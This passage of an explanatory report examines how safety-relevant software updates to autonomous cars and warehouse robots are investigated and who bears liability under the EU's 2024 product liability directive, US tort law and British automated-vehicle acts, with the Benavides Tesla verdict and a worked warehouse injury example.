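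Better detection can hide an improvement. If an update halves the true rate of incidents, but monitors now catch one in two instead of one in four, the reported count stays the same. The difference between manufacturers suggests how large the effect of detection can be. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,439 reports of crashes with driver assistance on, about 85% of the total, and Ford for 35. The NTSB attributes much of the gap to how companies learn of crashes, since Tesla's cars send crash data automatically and Ford's programs were not designed to do so. If Ford added automatic crash reports in an update, its count would probably jump the next month, even if the cars drove as before.

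A change in reporting rules can make a fleet appear safer. Since June 16, 2025, manufacturers of driver-assisted cars have not had to report a crash solely because a vehicle was towed. Reports would therefore fall after an update released that month even if the update had no effect on safety. NHTSA also warns that companies sometimes mislabeled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, under earlier versions of its crash-reporting order.

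Vendors also tend to repair a behavior just after a month with many incidents. Some of those months are bad luck, and the next month will usually be better whatever the vendor does. To avoid crediting the repair for this improvement, an investigator should compare the incident rate after the update with the rate over a long earlier period, not just the weeks that prompted the update.

### Who is best placed to find the cause

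The vendor can usually find the cause fastest because it has the logs, the old software versions and the replay tools. Waymo's engineers explained the school bus fault about a month after the first known event. But a vendor has a reason to prefer attributing an incident to a narrow fault it has already fixed, and few outsiders can check its account.

NHTSA can use heavy penalties to compel answers, compare those answers with complaints from other sources, and seek a recall. But when it asked Waymo for a reconstruction of each event, Waymo's engineers had to prepare it from the company's own data. The agency can detect contradictions in a company's answers more easily than it can notice information that was carefully left out.

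The NTSB cannot fine a company or order a recall, but it explains its reasoning in full and examines the regulator as well as the vendor. In its Ford report, it called NHTSA's failure to require better data "alarming". It also brings other parties into its investigations. In the Austin case, the NTSB says these are Waymo and the school district, whose cameras provide evidence that Waymo does not control. But its investigations are slow. The Ford report came 25 months after the San Antonio crash, enough time for a vendor that updates every two weeks to release more than 50 versions.

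Vendors could shorten that delay by keeping a working copy of every release, with its maps, models and settings, for at least five years. After a serious incident, an outside investigator would choose scenes to replay, and the vendor would run the versions from before and after the update on them while the investigator watched. The investigator should include some scenes whose outcomes they already know from other evidence, such as bus camera footage, to test whether the vendor's replay reproduces real behavior.

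The equivalent for a warehouse is simpler. A technician who works for neither the vendor nor the site could compare the old and new software versions with a test object and a tape measure, if the vendor agrees to reload the old one.

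## Who is liable for harm after an update

Once an investigator has linked an injury to an update, a court may have to decide who pays. The decision depends partly on product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm caused by their defective products. This liability is often strict, which means the injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless.

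Product liability law developed for goods that were finished when they left the factory. The maker of a ladder has no influence over it after the sale, so courts judge the ladder as it was when sold. If a rung breaks because a later owner sawed into it, the maker is not liable.

Under the European Union's 1985 product liability directive, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. Suppose a vendor delivered a warehouse carrier in 2022 that could stop within 1.08 meters, and in 2025 sent an update that lengthened the distance to 1.98 meters. The vendor could use this defense even though it made the change itself. An injured worker could still sue for negligence under national law, and German courts expect manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale. But the vendor could defend itself by showing that it had taken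 reasonable care.

The defense makes sense for a company that no longer controls its product, but a vendor that can change the software overnight still has that control.

### The European directive of 2024

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two identical robots may fall under different laws for years.

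Software counts as a product, whether it is stored on a machine, runs in the cloud or comes by subscription. A digital service that a machine needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component of the machine if the manufacturer controls the service. A robot vendor is therefore liable for a defective model on its own server, even if the customer never installed anything.

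A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company. A vendor that can update a connected robot therefore controls that robot even in a year when the vendor sends no update. The manufacturer also controls changes made by other companies if it authorizes or consents to them.

A court judges a product's safety as of the time it left the manufacturer's control, which for a connected machine may be many years after the sale. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect comes from software it controls, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a vendor sells a carrier in 2027 and later updates it to run faster than its scanner can handle, the vendor is liable as if it had sold the carrier that way.

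The vendor can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge. According to the directive's preamble, this includes knowledge that emerges at any time during the vendor's period of control. If researchers publish a weakness in a neural network in 2029, the vendor cannot use this defense for an injury in 2030, even if no expert could have found the weakness in 2027. Member states may abolish the defense.

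The directive does not oblige vendors to send updates, but it makes them liable for some injuries caused by their failure to send one. This liability does not apply if the vendor supplied the update and the owner failed to install it, because installation was outside the vendor's control. For example, an owner might decline a repair for a car that fails to detect cyclists in low sun. If the car had the fault when she bought it, the vendor cannot use the defense that the defect arose later, and her delay does not reduce what the vendor owes an injured cyclist. If the danger arose after the sale, for example because attackers found a new way into the software, the vendor may owe the cyclist nothing, leaving the cyclist to claim from the owner and her insurer. If the owner is hurt, a court can reduce or refuse her compensation.

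### Evidence, presumptions and contracts

An injured person rarely knows what an update changed. Under the directive, once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can make the vendor compile new documents, such as a list of the changes in each version, and present them in a form she can understand. To protect trade secrets, the court can restrict who reads them.

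The court must presume that the product was defective if the vendor fails to disclose this evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Under the preamble, a product without the logging equipment required by law also counts as breaking a safety rule. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if defects of that kind typically cause such harm.

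If a case is still too complex to prove after disclosure, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the injured person does not have to explain how the model works.

The vendor can rebut every presumption. It might replay the scene and show that the previous version would have hit her too. That would show that the update didn't cause the collision, but the vendor could still be liable, because the directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, and a robot that is unsafe under both versions is defective.

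No contract or national law can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The caps in robot rental contracts therefore affect only how the companies split the cost. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to private property, but not property used only for work, so a warehouse would have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of a smashed rack.

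### Older machines that receive new updates

Nearly all the machines now on roads and in warehouses went on the market before December 9, 2026, and it is unclear whether an update can bring one of them under the new directive. The preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, dated from the day of the update, so a 2024 carrier that receives a substantial update in 2028 would count as a 2028 product. However, the articles apply the directive to products "placed on the market or put into service" after the start date, and they define both terms by first supply or first use, which for this carrier was in 2024. The article on scope does not mention modified products, although the article on time limits does. A court would probably follow the preamble, since the directive is meant to make whoever controls a change liable for it, but the vendor could reasonably argue that the directive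 does not apply.

The larger obstacle is that the change must be "substantial". The directive uses the definition in product safety law where there is one, and a vendor's planned updates to its own robots probably fall outside the Machinery Regulation's definition. Where safety law sets no threshold, as seems to be the case for cars, the directive applies its own test. The update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the manufacturer's first risk assessment, and it must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. An update that turned a driver-assisted car into one that drives itself would meet this test. The lane-change model that accepts a 40-meter gap increases the risk, but the carmaker could argue that the car's performance has not changed.

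An injured person could avoid the question by arguing that the update is itself a new product. Software is a product under the directive, so an update released in 2028 would be a product placed on the market in 2028, however old the robots running it are. The vendor would reply that an update made only for robots it had already delivered is a change to an old product. No court has ruled on this issue, which will affect almost every connected machine in use today.

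Whether an update counts as a separate product also matters for the directive's time limit. Claims expire ten years after a product goes on the market, and only a substantial modification restarts the period. Suppose a carrier goes on the market in January 2027, receives a faulty update in November 2036 that is not a substantial modification, and injures someone in February 2037. The injured person has no claim against the vendor under the directive, though the update is only three months old, unless the court treats the update as a separate product.

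### American law after the sale

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, courts assess whether a product was defective at the time of sale. In many states, a person who claims that a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

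An update can make a design defect easier to prove. Suppose an update shortens the gap a car requires for a lane change from 60 meters to 40, and the new model contributes to a crash. The plaintiff can point to the 60-meter model that ran on the same car a month earlier. The carmaker can hardly argue that this alternative was impractical, although it can argue that the benefits of the shorter gap outweighed the risk. The plaintiff can also sue for ordinary negligence, because the company sent the update after the sale and she can argue that it did so carelessly.

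A seller's duties to act after a sale are weaker. Under the Restatement, a seller must warn of a danger it discovers later if the risk is substantial, it can identify the users, they probably don't know of the danger, it can reach them effectively, and the risk justifies the burden. These conditions often protected lawnmower makers, who did not know who owned their machines. They offer little protection to a vendor that can show a warning on every screen in its fleet. But the Restatement does not require a seller to recall a product unless the government orders it to, though a seller that chooses to carry out a recall is liable if it does so carelessly. A vendor that could repair a known fault overnight may therefore have a duty to warn its customers but no duty under the Restatement to send the repair. Federal recall law fills part of this gap for cars, but not for warehouse robots.

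Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a repair made after her injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. She can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. The rule is meant to keep companies from leaving a danger in place for fear that a repair will be treated as an admission of fault.

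Suppose a car with the 40-meter model crashes on March 10, and on March 20 the carmaker starts restoring the 60-meter model in stages. The person hurt on March 10 cannot use the restoration to prove a defect, but she can still use the 60-meter model as her alternative design, because it came before her injury. If a car still waiting for the repair hurts someone on March 25, the jury can hear that the carmaker already had the repair and had not yet installed it on that car, because the rule covers only measures taken after the injury. Some state courts, including California's, admit later repairs in strict liability cases, reasoning that a mass producer would repair its product anyway to avoid further lawsuits.

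The directive falls between these positions. A better version does not by itself make the old one defective, but a court must take a recall into account.

| What happened | EU directive of 2024 | Most American states |
|---|---|---|
| An update introduced the fault | Vendor liable, even though the fault arose after the sale | Vendor may be liable for a defective design or negligence |
| Vendor never sent an update needed for safety | Vendor liable if it controls the software | Often a duty to warn, seldom a duty to repair |
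| Owner did not install the repair | Vendor still liable for faults present at the sale; the owner's own claim may shrink | Jury may give the owner a share of the fault |
| Vendor repaired the fault after the injury | Does not prove a defect, but a recall counts as evidence | Federal courts exclude it as proof of a defect; some state courts admit it |

### The Benavides verdict

The best-known American verdict on driver assistance concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

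The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. McGee accepted that watching the road was his job and that he would have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away.

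Autopilot had by then played a part in more than a dozen American deaths, but no trial had produced a significant finding of liability, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and found that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

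Under the EU directive, a defective car's manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation even if a third party's carelessness contributed to the harm. Tesla would have owed about $129 million and would then have had to recover McGee's share from him under national law. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

Tesla has appealed the $243 million Autopilot crash verdict to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would cut the total to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026)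 argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there seem to be no reports of a ruling.

The main argument about the car itself concerns dates. The plaintiffs told the jury that the car lacked a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that these features were not standard in 2019. It relies on a Florida statute under which courts judge a design by the knowledge available "at the time of manufacture, not at the time of loss or injury". Neither side had to decide what "manufacture" means for a car that changes after it is built. If it meant only building the car, a court would judge a 2026 software release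 by what engineers knew in 2019. Using the release date would make more sense.

The verdict settles very little about updates because the plaintiffs objected to features missing from a three-month-old car, not to a change Tesla made after the sale. It also does not bind other courts. A ruling by the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight, but federal judges can only predict how Florida's own courts would interpret the statute.

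In December 2023, Tesla carried out a recall by remote update that, among other changes, made its cars warn inattentive drivers more often. In an order of June 30, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let plaintiffs suing Tesla use the recall to show that the precaution was feasible, but not to prove Tesla at fault. The court noted that the issue was largely moot because Tesla did not dispute that it could have made the change. Other vendors will find it just as hard to argue that a remote repair is impractical once they have sent one.

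Tesla also wanted to exclude other Autopilot crashes unless the cars had the same hardware and software versions. Judge Bloom postponed that decision and ordered the plaintiffs to describe, for each crash, how its version of Autopilot differed from McGee's. Tesla's proposed rule would be very hard on people injured by fleets that are updated every few weeks, because almost no earlier crash would involve the same version. It would be fairer to admit evidence of an earlier crash if the part of the software at issue had not changed between the two crashes. Only the vendor can easily show whether it had.

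Such cases depend heavily on the vendor's cooperation in disclosing data. Electrek reported that Tesla denied having certain crash data, that an outside expert later retrieved it, and that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Under the new directive, a European court would presume a defect if the vendor failed to disclose relevant data.

Few other cases have reached a jury. In September 2026 Tesla confidentially settled a lawsuit over a February 2023 crash in California, in which a 2014 Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck at about 70 mph, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The driver died and his brother was badly hurt. A trial might have shown how a jury treats a nine-year-old car whose maker can still change its software.

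### British insurance rules

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires insurers to compensate people injured in an accident that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself. The injured people do not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker.

The Act lets the policy limit this cover when an accident is the direct result of a missing safety-critical update and the insured person knew, or ought to have known, that the update was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. If the insured person was hurt herself, the insurer may refuse to pay her. If the car hurt someone else, the insurer must still pay that person but may recover the money from her, as far as the policy allows.

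A lot depends on what she ought to have known. The message "This update corrects a braking fault. Do not use automated driving until you install it" makes the danger clear. If the message only promises "improved lane changes", she has no warning of danger, and an insurer that relied on that message should lose. Carmakers that describe repairs vaguely to avoid bad publicity would make this clause hard to apply. The Act does not cover driver-assisted cars, and in the first four years after it came into force in 2021, the government listed no vehicle as able to drive itself.

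The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible to the British government for how a self-driving vehicle drives. This company, called the authorized self-driving entity, is typically the carmaker or the developer of the driving software. It has to be of good repute, financially sound and able to meet its obligations for as long as the authorization lasts. The regulator can fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorization, if the vehicles stop driving safely and legally, including after an update. Hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but keeps other duties, such as insuring it. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

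The 2024 Act names the responsible company but leaves the insurer to pay injured people directly. The insurer's claim against the carmaker may fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which courts still assess a product as it was when the maker supplied it. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, began reviewing the 1987 Act in 2025. Until Parliament changes that Act, an insurer that pays for an accident caused by a faulty update may have to prove negligence to recover the money.

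### Whether liability discourages updates

Legal scholars proposed linking liability to continuing control well before the EU did. Bryant Walker Smith argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014) that a seller's duties should grow as it gains more information about its products and their users, more access to them and more control over them. For example, a carmaker in 1990 could not have known that a customer was repeatedly ignoring the road, but Tesla had a record of every lockout in McGee's car and neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

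In *The Internet of Torts* (2019), Rebecca Crootof examines companies that remotely alter or switch off devices such as cars and alarms. She found that contract terms and narrow readings of tort law together protect these companies from lawsuits, and proposed reforms to both. The EU's ban on contracting out of liability is a step toward the reforms she proposed, at least for physical injury.

One objection to basing liability on control is that it gives vendors a reason to give up control. Under the EU directive, a vendor that stops sending updates but still could send them remains in control. A vendor that shut down its update system could argue that its control had ended, and its customers would be left with robots that nobody could patch. The Cyber Resilience Act limits this for new robots by requiring manufacturers to support them for a set period.

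Liability for updates could also lead vendors to send fewer of them. The Chamber of Commerce similarly warns in its brief that large verdicts will lead companies to leave out safety features. Burke and Robertson, writing about driving shared by people and machines, are also concerned with encouraging updates.

The worry that liability discourages updates is most justified when an update is useful but optional. Suppose a new braking model would prevent ten injuries a year in a fleet and cause one that the old model would have avoided. If the vendor installs it, the vendor may have to pay for that one injury. If it keeps the old model, it has to pay for the ten only if that model was defective, and the EU directive does not treat a model as defective just because a better one exists. A vendor whose old model was not defective would therefore face fewer claims if it did not update, and ten people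 a year would suffer injuries that the update would have prevented.

Excusing the vendor from liability for the one injury would correct this imbalance, but the injured person would then bear the loss from an update that made everyone else safer. It would be better to also make the vendor liable for withholding improvements. If it has tested an improvement, knows that it prevents serious injuries and can install it at almost no cost, a court could treat leaving it out as a defect. The directive already does this for updates "necessary to maintain safety", and courts could read those words broadly. Vendors also have reasons besides lawsuits to send good updates, since customers want better machines and regulators can order recalls. No study seems to have measured whether liability has slowed updates, so the size of the effect is a guess.

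### A rented robot injures a worker

The warehouse with 40 carriers rents them, and they went into service in March 2027. One Monday the vendor raises their top speed from 1.2 to 1.8 m/s without notice. On Wednesday a picker steps out 1.5 meters in front of a carrier, which can no longer stop within that distance and hits her at 1.2 m/s. Suppose her injury costs 600,000 (euros in Germany, dollars in the United States): 200,000 for treatment, 150,000 in lost wages and 250,000 for pain and lasting disability. German courts usually award much less for pain, but using the same figures makes the two systems easier to compare.

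In Germany, the employers' statutory accident insurer pays for the injured worker's treatment and part of her wages, say 300,000 in total, whoever was at fault. In return, she generally cannot sue the warehouse. She can sue the vendor, because renting out a robot counts as putting a product on the market or into service. Her coworkers' accounts of carriers that became faster on Monday should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order the vendor to disclose its version records. A carrier that cannot stop within its protective field probably breaks EU machinery rules, in which case the court would presume a defect.

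The vendor's defenses are weak. It cannot argue that the fault arose after delivery, or that the warehouse should have tested the new speed, since another party's omission does not reduce its liability to the picker. A court could reduce her compensation if it found her careless for stepping out without looking, but manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable lapses of attention. The vendor therefore owes the full 600,000, half to the picker and half to the accident insurer, which takes over the part of her claim that it has already paid.

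German case law may reduce that sum. When an employer shares the blame but is immune, German courts have long reduced an outside company's liability by the employer's share, because the company cannot recover that share from the employer. If the warehouse's share were 30%, the vendor would owe 420,000. The directive's rule on third parties seems to forbid this reduction, but the directive also leaves national law on recourse intact, and courts will have to reconcile the two.

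In the United States, workers' compensation insurance would similarly pay for treatment and typically two-thirds of lost wages, or 300,000 in this case. The picker generally could not sue her employer, but she could sue the vendor, since most states treat companies that rent out products commercially like sellers. She would argue that the old speed was a safer alternative design, that the vendor gave no warning, and that it sent the update carelessly.

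Suppose an injured warehouse worker's damages are 600,000, and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the vendor and 30% on the warehouse. In some states the vendor pays only its own share, 420,000, and in others it pays the whole 600,000. The compensation insurer can usually take back the 300,000 it paid her from what she wins, so she ends up with 420,000 or 600,000 in total, before lawyers' fees. A vendor that pays the full amount usually cannot recover the warehouse's 180,000 share from an employer protected by compensation law, unless the rental contract contains an indemnity, in which case the warehouse could end up paying for an update it did not know about.

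The integrator is the least exposed to liability, because it set the protective field correctly for 1.2 m/s and nobody told it about the change. It could be liable for negligence if the vendor had asked it to approve the new speed and it agreed without measuring anything. Its position is different for a robot arm built into a cell, because the integrator is normally the manufacturer of the finished cell. If it authorized the arm vendor to update the arm, then in the EU the picker could sue both companies for the full amount, and they would have to divide it between themselves.

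| Party | Germany, under the 2024 directive | United States, in most states |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Liable without proof of carelessness | Liable for a defective design, a missing warning or negligence |
| Warehouse | Immune from the picker's claim, except for deliberate harm; the accident insurer can recover from it after gross negligence | Immune from the picker's claim; may owe the vendor under an indemnity |
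| Integrator | Liable if careless, or if it made the finished machine | Liable if careless, or if it sold the finished system |
| Accident or compensation insurer | Pays first, then takes over part of the claim against the vendor | Pays first, then takes its money back from what the picker wins |

Small changes to the facts can change who pays and how much. A truck driver hit in the same aisle is not the warehouse's employee, so in the United States he could sue the warehouse as well as the vendor. If the picker had stepped out only one meter ahead, the old version would have hit her too, but at 0.5 m/s instead of 1.7 m/s. American courts call the added harm an enhanced injury, and the vendor owes compensation for that part, such as the difference between a bruise and a broken leg. Under the Restatement, the vendor owes compensation for all the harm if nobody can separate the two parts, though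 some states don't follow this rule.

If the carriers had gone into service in 2024, little would change in the United States. In Germany, the picker would probably have to rely on the 1985 rules, which would let the vendor argue that the carriers were safe when it delivered them. She would then need to win a negligence claim or persuade the court that the update was a new product.

Under the new directive, an injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. If nobody tells them that an update changed the machines' speed, that period may not begin until they find out.
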